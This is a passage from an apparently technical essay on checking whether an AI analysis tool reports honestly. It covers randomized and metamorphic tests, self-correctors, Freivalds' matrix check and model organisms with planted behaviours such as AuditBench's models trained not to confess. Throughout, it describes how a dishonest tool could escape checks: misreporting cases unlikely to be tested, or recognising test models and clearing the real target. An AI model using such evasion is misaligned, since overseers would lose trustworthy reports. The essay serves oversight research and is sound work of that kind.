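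Such a generator misses the tool that swaps the largest and smallest positive scores. That tool violates the original relations only when two units tie. If the generator draws weights from a continuous distribution, active units almost never tie, and the tool passes however long the tester runs the generator. A generator that sometimes copies a unit would catch it. Suppose the correct scores are 5, 5 and 1, and the first two units are identical. The tool must swap only one of the tied units, so it might return 1, 5 and 5. Exchanging the identical units leaves the network unchanged, so the tool returns the same scores again, but the renumbering relation requires 5, 1 and 5. Drawing weights from a few small whole numbers would also produce ties often.

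Code coverage doesn't reliably reveal such gaps. Walkinshaw and colleagues calculated how many random tests are enough before further tests are unlikely to reach new code, and checked the result on 7,198 pieces of Java software and a simulated self-driving car. But the calculation applies only to code that the chosen test distribution has a reasonable chance of reaching. That excludes code behind a rare trigger, so coverage can level off even though no test has activated the trigger.

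Testers can randomise the relations as well as the inputs. *Metamorphic Fuzzing of C++ Libraries*, by Lascu, Donaldson and colleagues, describes a program that builds different sequences of library calls that ought to give the same result. It might replace a multiplication with repeated additions, then replace each addition with something equivalent. Mismatches between the results exposed 21 bugs in four of the six libraries tested. The user still has to supply the equivalences and the input generator, and the researchers note that a more careful choice of input distribution might find more bugs.

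For the scoring tool, a similar program could renumber and rescale a network repeatedly, in random order. This would catch tools that satisfy the relations only after one simple change. It would not catch the equal split, since a tool that satisfies each relation on every network also satisfies every chain of them.

### Property-based tests written by language models

Testers may want an AI system to write the properties and generators too. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with example-based tests, which pair particular inputs with expected outputs. A much larger set of tests had shown that 21 of the 164 standard solutions in HumanEval were faulty. The researchers kept the 16 whose faults involved boundary values, slow performance or unusual input patterns, and Claude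 Sonnet 4 wrote both types of test for each problem.

| Method | Faulty programs caught, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Property-based tests | 11 |
| Example-based tests | 11 |
| Both together | 13 |

Each method caught two programs that the other missed. In one, the property-based tests tried Fibonacci numbers up to the 100th and found that the program was too slow, while the examples stopped at the 35th. In another, a function should have returned one value for prime numbers and a second for everything else, but it treated zero and negative numbers as primes. The examples caught this because they included 0, −1 and −7. The property-based generator started at 1 in every test, so no number of runs could have found the fault.

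Both methods missed three programs, two of them because neither method tried large enough integers. The study covered only 16 problems and one model, which is now old, so it can't show that either method is better, and a statistical test found no significant difference. But the researchers had to discard only 7 of 146 property-based tests as bad, compared with 48 of 468 examples. This makes sense, since a model writing an example has to work out the right answer itself.

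Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried two AI-based test writers on ten much larger programs, including compilers, databases and deep-learning libraries. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest, so current language models can find real faults in mature software. However, specialised fuzzers, which generate inputs for one type of software, reached more of the code in the compilers and the database PostgreSQL. Most of the programs in the study take highly structured inputs, namely text in a language of their own. Trained models are also highly structured, so a generator built specifically for them may be worth the effort.

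None of these test writers had a reason to leave anything out. If the tool's author also writes the generator, an input range that starts at 1 instead of 0 could hide a misreport, and it would look like the ordinary oversight that Tanaka's group found. The tester should at least choose the ranges independently of the tool's author.

### Sampling more where misreports cost more

Drawing tests in proportion to use gives the best-known guarantee, but most of the tests then cover routine cases. Suppose that 1% of reports help to decide whether to release a model. Of 3,000 tests drawn in proportion to use, about 30 will involve these reports. If all 30 pass, the upper limit on the misreport rate for release decisions is still about 9.5%. If the tester instead draws 1,500 tests from each group and all of them pass, the limit is 0.2% for both. This is twice the proportional limit for routine reports,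 but nearly 50 times lower than the one for release decisions.

The tester can still estimate an overall rate by weighting each group's result by its share of real use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes for testing AI systems. Those shares are often guesses. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) shows that the best testing plan for one pattern of use can do badly under another, and recommends a plan that performs acceptably across the plausible patterns. Separate limits for each group are safer here because they don't depend on the shares.

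Random tests are much more informative when the tester knows which small region of inputs could cause a failure and samples inside it. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. These make up about 0.57% of its real inputs, or one in 176, so a test drawn from that region is 176 times more informative than an ordinary one. Their software finds such regions from the branches in the program's code, proves what it can about each one, and samples the rest. So far they have tried it on programs that take a few whole numbers, which are much simpler inputs than the neural network an analysis tool would take.

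### Checking reports in live use

The simplest way to get test inputs with the right distribution is to use the real ones, since the tester then doesn't need to know the distribution of uses. The tester lets the tool produce its reports, then chooses some at random and investigates them thoroughly, for example by altering the target and observing how the target's output changes. Because the tester chooses after the tool has answered, the tool can't behave differently on the reports that will be checked.

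If the tester checks 100 of 1,000 reports at random, a tool that misreports on ten of them escapes detection about 35% of the time, and one that misreports on only one escapes 90% of the time. The tester should wait for the checks before acting on a report, because discovering a misreport after a company has released the model may be too late. For the few reports with serious consequences, it seems better to check them all.

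Patterns of use also change. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) suggests monitoring them during operation and recalculating the risk when they shift. The tester can then run more tests on the kinds of use that have become more common. For instance, a tool that passed its tests on small language models would need new tests when people start using it on much larger ones.

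### The author's best reply

If the tester weights some cases more heavily than others, an author that can guess the weights has a reason to make the tool misreport the cases least likely to be tested. Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013), in *Randomizing regression tests using game theory*, describe a similar temptation for ordinary developers, who often know which tests a company will run and may submit poorly tested code for the parts those tests don't cover. They propose choosing the tests at random, with probabilities calculated using game theory.

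The usual model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds after observing it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reports that Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used programs based on such games. The defender's plan is a set of probabilities for where to place guards. An attacker may know these probabilities without knowing where the guards will be today. Similarly, someone who builds a deceptive tool may know how the tests are generated without knowing which test will come next.

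Suppose a misreport is worth 10 to the author on release decisions, 4 on retraining decisions and 1 on routine experiments, and the tester has time to check only one of these areas thoroughly.

| Tester's plan | Author's best choice | Author's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each area with equal probability | Release | 6.7 |
| Always check release decisions | Retraining | 4 |
| Check release 71% of the time, retraining 29% | Either of these | 2.9 |

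The best plan makes the author indifferent between the two most valuable areas. If q is the probability of a check on release decisions, then 10(1 − q) = 4q, which gives q = 5/7. Routine experiments get no checks, because a certain gain of 1 there is less than the author's expected gain of about 2.9 from either of the other two areas.

MacQueen and Wright (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, apply this reasoning to organisations that lack the resources to run every available malware detector. Attackers exploit the gaps in any fixed selection, so the organisation should choose its detectors at random, using calculated probabilities. In their comparison, based on real data about malware and known vulnerabilities, this method outperformed several simpler strategies under a wide range of assumptions.

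Nobody has comparable data about what an AI author might want, so a cautious tester could assume that the author gains whatever the tester would lose, and set the probability of testing each area by how much harm a mistake there would do. The areas in the example are also very broad. Within release decisions, the author could misreport only one model, or the answer to one question about it, and a tester who samples that area at random may never draw that case. Randomising prevents the author from relying on a whole area going unchecked, but does little to catch a misreport confined to a single input.

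## Relations strong enough to force correct answers

A program that is wrong on a single input will almost certainly pass random tests. For some tasks, though, a user can get the right answer for that input by running the program on other inputs and combining the results. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They treated the program as a black box, so their proofs don't depend on who wrote it or why it might be wrong.

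### Checkers, self-testers and self-correctors

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld then added self-testers and self-correctors. Each of these procedures runs an untrusted program P on inputs it selects, partly at random, to get information about the function f that P is supposed to compute.

A program checker tests whether a program P gives the right answer on one chosen input x. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2015) defines it as a checker that passes P with probability at least 2/3 if P is right on every input, and fails P with probability at least 2/3 if P(x) is wrong. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may pass or fail it.

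A self-tester tests the program as a whole. With probability at least 2/3 in each case, it passes a program that is always right and fails one that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A program that is wrong on a smaller fraction may pass or fail. The 2/3 is only a convention, because running the test 101 times and taking the majority result gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand.

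If P is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a self-corrector returns f(x) with probability at least 1 − β for every x, including those on which P is wrong. The user can make β as small as they like by running the self-corrector longer. As Trevisan (2004) explains in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, the user uses the self-tester and self-corrector together, discarding any program that fails the self-test and running the others only through the self-corrector.

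Comparing a program for f with a second one can miss errors because, as Warmbrand (2003) argues in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, two programs for the same task often contain the same mistake. The theory therefore requires the tester's own work to take less time than any correct program for f would need, so that the tester can't simply compute f again.

### The linearity test

The best-known self-tester is for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is f(x) = 7x on the numbers 0 to 99, where arithmetic wraps around at 100, so f(40) = 280 − 200 = 80. In each round, the tester draws x and y at random, runs P on x, y and x + y, and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y).

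This is an ordinary metamorphic relation with three inputs. What makes it unusual is a theorem about the inputs that nobody tested. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, states it as follows: if P differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, each round fails with probability at least

min(δ/2, 0.1666).

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give 2/9 instead of 0.1666. For functions from bit strings to a single bit, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves the stronger bound that a round fails with probability at least δ.

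If P differs from every linear function on at least 5% of inputs, each round fails with probability at least 2.5%, so 182 rounds expose P with probability 99%. *Stability of approximate group actions* (2020) points out that the number of rounds needed, like the number of ordinary random tests, doesn't depend on how many inputs there are.

The proof uses an idea that Magniez credits to Don Coppersmith in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*. Suppose the probability μ that a round fails is below 1/6. For a given x, each y gives a candidate for the correct answer at x, namely P(x + y) − P(y). Let g(x) be the most common candidate.

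1. P and g agree on most inputs. If P(x) is not g(x), at least half the votes at x differ from P(x), and each of those votes is a failed round. So P and g can differ on at most a fraction 2μ of inputs.
2. The votes are nearly unanimous. The votes of y and z agree if P(x + y) + P(z) = P(x + z) + P(y). Both sides should equal P(x + y + z), and each does so unless a round with a random pair of inputs fails. Two random votes therefore agree with probability at least 1 − 2μ, so the most common vote must have at least that share.
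3. g is linear. For any x and y, draw a random z. With probability at least 1 − 6μ, three equations all hold: g(x) = P(x + y + z) − P(y + z), g(y) = P(y + z) − P(z), and g(x + y) = P(x + y + z) − P(z). Adding the first two gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Since 6μ is less than 1, at least one z makes all three equations true, and g does not depend on z.

P therefore matches the linear function g on all but a fraction 2μ of inputs, which is the contrapositive of the theorem. The sketch assumes that x + y = y + x. *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions* (2004) extends the result to operations where the order matters.

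A tester who tolerates many violations loses the guarantee. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 26 and the outputs from 0 to 8, both wrapping around, and P divides its input by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The relation holds for 7 of every 9 pairs of inputs, because it fails only when both inputs round in the same direction. Yet every linear function agrees with P on only 3 of the 27 inputs. According to *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025), the guarantee holds for all finite groups when the pass rate is above 7/9, but the test can fail "catastrophically" below that. A tester who rejects a program at the first violation doesn't have this problem.

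### Right form, wrong constant

By the theorem, P is close to some linear function, but that function may not be f. If f(x) = 7x and P(x) = 9x, P passes every round on every input.

To exclude the wrong constant, the tester needs one known value, such as f(1) = 7. Warmbrand describes a neighbour test that uses this value. The tester draws z at random and checks that P(z + 1) = P(z) + f(1). If P agrees with 9x on 95% of inputs, the difference P(z + 1) − P(z) is 9 instead of 7 at least 90% of the time, so a few rounds expose the error. Checking only P(1) could miss it, because a program could return 7 there and 9x everywhere else, and the linearity test would rarely detect the exception.

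Warmbrand also gives the number of rounds for programs that multiply modulo a chosen number. For a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, the tester runs about 6,900 linearity rounds and 192 neighbour rounds. It passes a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails one that is wrong on at least one in 16. This takes many more rounds than the earlier 182 because the tester has to tell a small error rate from a larger one instead of rejecting at the first violation.

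Devadas and Rubinfeld extend the method to functions of many numbers, but the tester then has to know one value of the function for each number in the input. A function of 10,000 activations requires 10,000 known values, which determine the whole function. The self-tester still saves work if the tester has to apply the function many times, but it can't reveal what the function is.

### Getting right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong

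Suppose P should compute 7x on the numbers 0 to 99, wrapping around at 100, but is wrong on five of them, including 40, the one the user cares about. P(40) returns 13 instead of 80. The user draws a random number, say 77, and runs P on 40 + 77, which wraps around to 17, and on 77. The answers are 19 and 39. Their difference is −20, which wraps around to 80, the correct answer.

In general, the user computes P(x + r) − P(r).

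1. Whatever x is, both r and x + r are equally likely to be any input.
2. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with probability 5%, so at least one is wrong with probability at most 10%.
3. If both are right, linearity makes the difference equal to f(x). Each try is therefore right at least 90% of the time, for every x.
4. The user repeats this 11 times with new random numbers and takes the majority. Six or more of the 11 tries go wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

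This result also holds if a dishonest author chose the 5% carefully, because the user draws r after the author hands over the program. Random tests can't catch a program that is wrong on one input in a million, but they don't need to here, because each try has at most a two-in-a-million chance of being wrong. To make the majority answer wrong for a particular x, the author would have to make P wrong on about a quarter of all inputs, and the self-tester would catch that within a few dozen rounds.

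The program can't determine which input x the user cares about from either question alone, because each is a uniformly random number. The two questions together reveal it, since (x + r) − r = x. A program that stored the first question could compute x when it received the second, then give a false answer. The user therefore has to run a fresh copy for each question and keep the copies from communicating.

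Trevisan explains self-correction in terms of error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The full list of P's answers is like a damaged message, and the relation lets the user recover any entry from a few others. The same idea works when f is a polynomial of degree d. The user picks a random line through x, runs P at d + 1 other points on the line, and computes f(x) from those answers. With degree 3 and errors on 5% of inputs, each try uses four answers and is right at least 80% of the time.

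Warmbrand calls the condition that makes this possible random self-reducibility. The user must be able to compute f(x) easily from the values of f at a few other inputs, each of which looks random by itself. Warmbrand's examples are all exact calculations on numbers, including multiplying whole numbers, polynomials and matrices, and raising numbers to a power in modular arithmetic.

### Checking a matrix product

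Much of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check such a product. A program receives matrices A and B and returns S, which is supposed to be their product. The tester draws a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and checks whether S·r = A·(B·r).

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the program returns S, which has 8 in place of 7. With r = (0, 1), S·r is (3, 8) and A·(B·r) is (3, 7), so the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (2, 4), so the check misses it. Two of the four possible vectors of 0s and 1s expose this error.

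Each round of the check catches any error with probability at least one half. If S is wrong, some row of S − AB has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, setting entry j to 0 or 1 gives two different totals for that row, and at most one of them can be zero. The check misses the error only if every row's total is zero, so twenty independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million.

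Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A round of the check takes at most 3 million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* presents a version in which the entries of r are random numbers between 0 and 1. With exact arithmetic, a single round of that version misses an error with probability zero.

When the program is untrusted, Freivalds' check has an advantage over self-correction because the tester runs the program only once. The tester draws r after the program has returned S, so it doesn't matter whether the program has a memory, recognises the matrices or would answer differently next time. The check also covers the exact product the user needs, so the tester doesn't have to ask whether the tests resemble real use.

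### When the answers can change between questions

Self-testing assumes that P is a fixed function. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma proposed a model without this assumption, in which an adversary may erase or alter up to t of the remaining answers after each answer the tester receives. In *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023) motivate the model partly with the example of a fraudster who has to release data in response to subpoenas and misrepresents the rest.

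The ordinary linearity test works badly in this model because, once the tester has asked about x and y, the adversary can guess that x + y is next and change that answer. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, note that the number of questions needed by any tester that relies on such triples is at least proportional to t.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use longer sums to make the tester's questions harder to predict. For functions of bit strings, the tester asks for the function's values at 2k random inputs, then at the sum of a randomly chosen half of them. With k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose the half. An adversary that can alter 1,000 answers after each of the first 20 questions can spoil at most about 11% of these sums. Longer sums also expose violations more often, with a probability that grows in proportion to k while kε is small. The number of questions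 then grows only as 1/ε plus the logarithm of t, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) obtains the same rate for linear functions on more general groups.

Arora and colleagues proved that testing linearity is impossible, however many questions the tester asks, once t exceeds 20ε² times the number of inputs. For ε = 5%, that is 5% of all the inputs after each question. Some other properties become untestable with much less interference. If the adversary can erase even one entry per question, no tester can determine whether a long list is close to sorted.

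The longer sums suit a large data set that someone can alter only gradually. They don't help against a program with memory, which can change all its remaining answers after any question. A tester therefore still has to run a fresh copy of the analysis tool for each question.

### Rounding errors

Analysis tools mostly work with real numbers, which computers round, so even a correct tool slightly violates exact equations. The tester has to allow some error, but Kiwi, Magniez and Santha explain in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size* why a fixed allowance is unsatisfactory. Rounding errors tend to grow with the numbers involved, so an allowance small enough to catch serious errors on small inputs rejects good programs on large ones.

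The guarantees also become weaker. Suppose the tester allows a fixed error β, and the linearity relation fails by more than β in one round out of 1,000. The theorem of Kiwi and colleagues then guarantees only that P is within 34β of some linear function on all but 6.4% of inputs up to a quarter of the size of those tested. Real programs may well do better than this. The proof uses the same voting argument as before, but takes the median vote instead of the most common one because rounded votes rarely agree exactly.

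If the allowance grows in proportion to the input, the ordinary test can accept a program that isn't close to any linear function. Kiwi and colleagues give a counterexample that, scaled down, becomes

P(x) = x + 0.01 · x · log₂(1 + |x|).

P never violates the relation by more than 1% of |x| + |y|. But P(1) is 1.01, while P(1,000,000) is about 1.2 million, so the multiplier drifts by almost a fifth. The drift is proportional to the allowance, so it would hardly matter with an allowance of one part in ten million. Magniez repaired the test by doubling x repeatedly until it is large, then checking that P(2^k · x + y) = 2^k · P(x) + P(y) within the allowance, which compares small inputs directly with large ones.

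Self-correction has a further difficulty with real numbers, because there is no way to draw uniformly from all of them. If x is 1,000 and r comes from a standard bell curve, x + r is always close to 1,000 and the program can easily recognise it. Arora and colleagues describe a solution by Fleming and Yoshida, who correct the function near zero and then extend it by scaling, since f(x) = 1,000 · f(x/1,000). For example, noise with a standard deviation of 100 hides an input of size 1 so well that any program's error rate on x + r is at most about 0.4 percentage points higher than on r. However, the rounding error now depends on the size of the noise and may be 100 times larger, so hiding the input better makes the answer less precise.

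When a task involves only adding and multiplying, the tester can sometimes avoid the problem by converting the inputs to whole numbers and doing the arithmetic exactly.

### Scores and gradients

The scoring tool has the right structure. If the incoming weights, biases and input stay fixed, each unit's correct score is its outgoing weight times a constant, so the correct scores are a linear function of the list of outgoing weights, a. The tester draws a random list r, runs the tool on the network with outgoing weights a + r and then with outgoing weights r, and subtracts the second set of scores from the first.

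A tool that misreports when it recognises the target can't recognise it by the outgoing weights, because the tester never shows them to the tool. If it recognises the incoming weights, which appear in every test, it has to misreport for most random outgoing weights too. The sum relation and the fifth relation, which together allow only the correct scores, would then expose it. The tester in effect tests the tool on the target itself, so does not have to hope that small random networks resemble the target.

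This method works less well for deeper networks. Scores based on gradients, such as conductance, are still linear in the weights of the final layer, so the tester can hide those weights in the same way. But a tool that recognises the earlier layers could always swap the scores of two units, and the swapped scores would still be linear in those weights and have the same total. As with the wrong constant, the tester needs some scores from another source to detect the swap.

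A tool that reports the gradient itself, meaning the output's sensitivity to each input number, is easier to check. Given a reported gradient g at input x, the tester draws a random direction v, runs the model f at two nearby points, and compares

(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h with g · v,

where h is a small step. This resembles Freivalds' check, in that the tester draws v after the tool has answered and needs no further answers from it. If v comes from a bell curve and the tester's allowance is a tenth of the size of the error in g, a round misses the error about 8% of the time, and five rounds miss it about 3 times in a million. The main nuisance is that networks with ReLU units have kinks. If the two points lie on opposite sides of one, the comparison can fail for a correct gradient, so the tester should repeat it with a smaller h.

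### Other analysis tasks

Much of what an analysis tool does lies somewhere between a matrix product and a judgement about a model's aims.

| Task | Check on the target itself | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply matrices of weights or activations | Freivalds' check | Errors within the rounding allowance |
| Compute a gradient | Compare with small changes in a random direction | Whether the gradient answers the user's question |
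| Fit a linear probe by least squares | Check that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every activation | Whether the labels mean what the tester thinks |
| Sort units by score | Look up random entries by binary search | A few entries in the wrong place |
| Find an input that sets off a hidden behaviour | Run the model on that input | A report that no such input exists |
| Decide whether a model is deceptive | None known | Everything |

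A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts some label, such as whether a statement is true. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error. The tool's weights are correct exactly when the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every activation used, which the tester can verify in one pass through the data. Passing this check proves that the tool found the best fit, but not that the model uses this information or that the probe will work on other statements.

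Sorting shows how much the choice of check matters. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) look for ways to check an output in much less time than it takes to read it. Comparing random neighbours in a list is a poor test. If the numbers 51 to 100 come before 1 to 50, only one of the 99 neighbouring pairs is out of order, although half the entries would have to move. Their tester instead picks a random entry and looks for it by binary search, which starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining list at each step. They prove that all entries this search can find are in the right order relative to one another, so if most random entries pass, most of the list is in order.

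This guarantee is too weak for some purposes. A dishonest tool could move one important unit from the top of a list of a million to the bottom, and the spot-check would probably miss it. A tester who cares about the top ten units could recompute every score and find the ten highest in a single pass through the list.

If a tool reports an input that triggers a hidden behaviour, the tester can check the result by running the model on that input, whoever wrote the tool. If the tool reports that no such input exists, the tester has nothing to run, so a dishonest author that wanted to protect the model would have the tool report none.

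No comparable relation is known for judging whether a model is deceptive. A self-corrector would need to turn the question about the target into questions about other models, each of which looked random by itself, and then combine the answers. Adding random numbers to a model's weights usually produces a model that does nothing sensible, and the tester learns nothing about the target from whether that model is deceptive. Freivalds' check has no counterpart either, because the tester has no quick calculation that a correct verdict must match.

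A tester can still ask the author to split such a tool into steps and return each step's result. The tester checks the matrix products, gradients and probe fits on the target itself, so the author can't falsify them by more than the rounding allowance. A person has to examine the choice of what to measure and the step from the measurements to a verdict about deception, because both are matters of judgement.

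## Whether test models can be told apart from real ones

No known relation can check a verdict such as "this model has a hidden behaviour". Testers can instead build test models and choose what behaviour to put in each, so they know the right verdict. For example, they might train one language model to favour a particular country, train another in the same way without that preference, and see whether the tool tells them apart. Researchers call a model trained to have a chosen fault a model organism.

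The tester has an oracle for the test models but not for the target. Suppose a tool reports correctly on 100 test models and then clears the target. If the tool can recognise test models, its author could have written it to analyse them honestly and clear everything else, so the 100 correct reports would be no evidence about the target. An honest tool can fail in a similar way. If only the test models with a hidden behaviour have had extra training, a tool that only detects extra training will get every test model right.

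Random testing bounds a tool's misreport rate only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the real ones. The tester therefore needs to know how much test models differ from real models, and whether a program could detect the difference.

### Networks compiled from programs

Testers can be most certain how a network works when it was built without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of its example programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" and the next averages the marks. Because the tester knows what every part does, they can check a tool's report against it.

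These networks are easy to recognise. The compiler reserves separate dimensions for each variable, which leaves most of the weights and activations at zero. In the letter-counting network, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, and the first and last layers do nothing. Lindner and colleagues also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers have.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to remove these marks and keep the known answers. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to imitate compiled networks part by part. The training works as follows:

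1. Take two inputs. Run the compiled network on the first, but replace the activations of one part with those that the second input produces.
2. Make the same replacement in the matching part of the new network, and train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Make replacements in the parts of the new network that match nothing, and penalise any change in the output. This stops those parts from doing some of the work.

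In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the new network's weights have almost the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. A program that searches for the parts responsible for a task also behaved more like it does on ordinary networks. But the new networks' gradients were very small, which comparing the weights alone would not reveal. The researchers think the gradients may be small because training continued until the networks met both requirements on every validation example.

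The networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task. If the real targets have billions of weights, a tool can recognise these test models by their size.

### Large models with a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a full-sized language model. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hard-coded answers as complete solutions. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for 56 in total.

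One way of planting a behaviour used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other used 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, that behaved this way. During testing, each model also received an instruction stating that it was PRISM-4.

An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour using various tools. Its success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, to 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read the model's internals raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the stronger training. A tester with only one of these groups could easily have misjudged the tools, even though nobody had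 designed the tools to deceive.

Sheshadri and colleagues made all 56 models by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small range of material. They warn that this may make the models' behaviours easier to find than behaviours that emerge during ordinary training.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that such training affects a model even on unrelated text. They studied 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, subtracted one version's activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), and averaged the differences.

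An existing technique translates activations into related words. When the researchers applied it to the average differences, 20 to 80% of the top words concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, the top words for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes included "culinary", although the text it was processing had nothing to do with food. An AI investigator with access to these results identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat with the models.

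A tool doesn't need to compare a test model with the exact version that the tester started from. In an experiment with ten of the models, the investigator did about as well when comparing them with an earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces of its own.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If all the training documents are about baking, training can reduce the error on all of them by shifting the model slightly towards baking all the time. The evidence supports this fairly well. When they removed the shift, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

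Models adapted to a specialised field showed weaker traces of the same kind as test models. If the tool's real targets include such models, a trace doesn't prove that a model is a test model.

### One behaviour, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. The current version of the study covers 61 models, plus 96 made by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The first version, from July 2026, covered 54.

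Most of the models started from OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. Because its training data are public, the researchers could, for one method, repeat part of its ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with examples of the quirk making up less than 2.5% of the data. The other six methods added the quirk afterwards, using example conversations, synthetic documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used.

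Four analysis tools gave very different results on models with the same quirk. Models that acquired it during ordinary post-training were usually the hardest or second hardest for two of the tools. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between methods were probably not just noise.

Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The researchers suggest that a distilled model learns the quirk from ordinary-looking answers and avoids the odd style of the original training material.

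This is encouraging, but the tools in the study had to name the quirk. A dishonest tool only has to recognise that a model is a test model, which may be much easier. For instance, a distilled model might hide its interest in submarines, but its phrasing or weights might still reveal how it was made.

### Whether unrelated data helps

The studies disagree about whether testers should mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible without losing the planted behaviour. In their experiments, adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents already reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two, none of their investigators reached an average grade above 2 out of 5.

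Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but found no consistent benefit. The unrelated data made the activation oracle much less accurate in two of eight comparisons and much more accurate in two others, and made little difference in the remaining four.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes test models made by training Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Mixing in chat data introduced new differences in the test models' written reasoning, which made it easier for another AI model to tell it from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the test models' reasoning texts used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the original's. The chat data had little to improve in the activations, which had shown almost no trace of the bias beforehand.

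Part of the disagreement may come from how strong the planted behaviour was. Szablewski's group kept its strength equal in the models they compared. In Minder's experiments, the unrelated data sometimes weakened the false beliefs, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, and a weaker belief may leave a weaker trace. Wang's group also measured something different, the style of the writing. Unrelated data can apparently remove one mark and add another, so a tester who uses such data should compare the models with and without it.

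### Test models that repeat their training documents

Some test models identify themselves in their answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined smaller AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from the PRISM-4 documents. The group collected 18,584 completions without telling the models they were PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the completions still mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, its fictional developer. When asked what had inspired an unnamed book's author, one model credited PRISM-4's unusual way of communicating.

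The group examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% to be complete non-sequiturs. About half of the non-sequiturs also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact.

A 15.2% leak rate is enough to identify a model almost every time. If each completion independently had this chance of leaking, 20 completions would contain at least one leak about 96% of the time, and an ordinary model would be unlikely to mention PRISM-4 at all.

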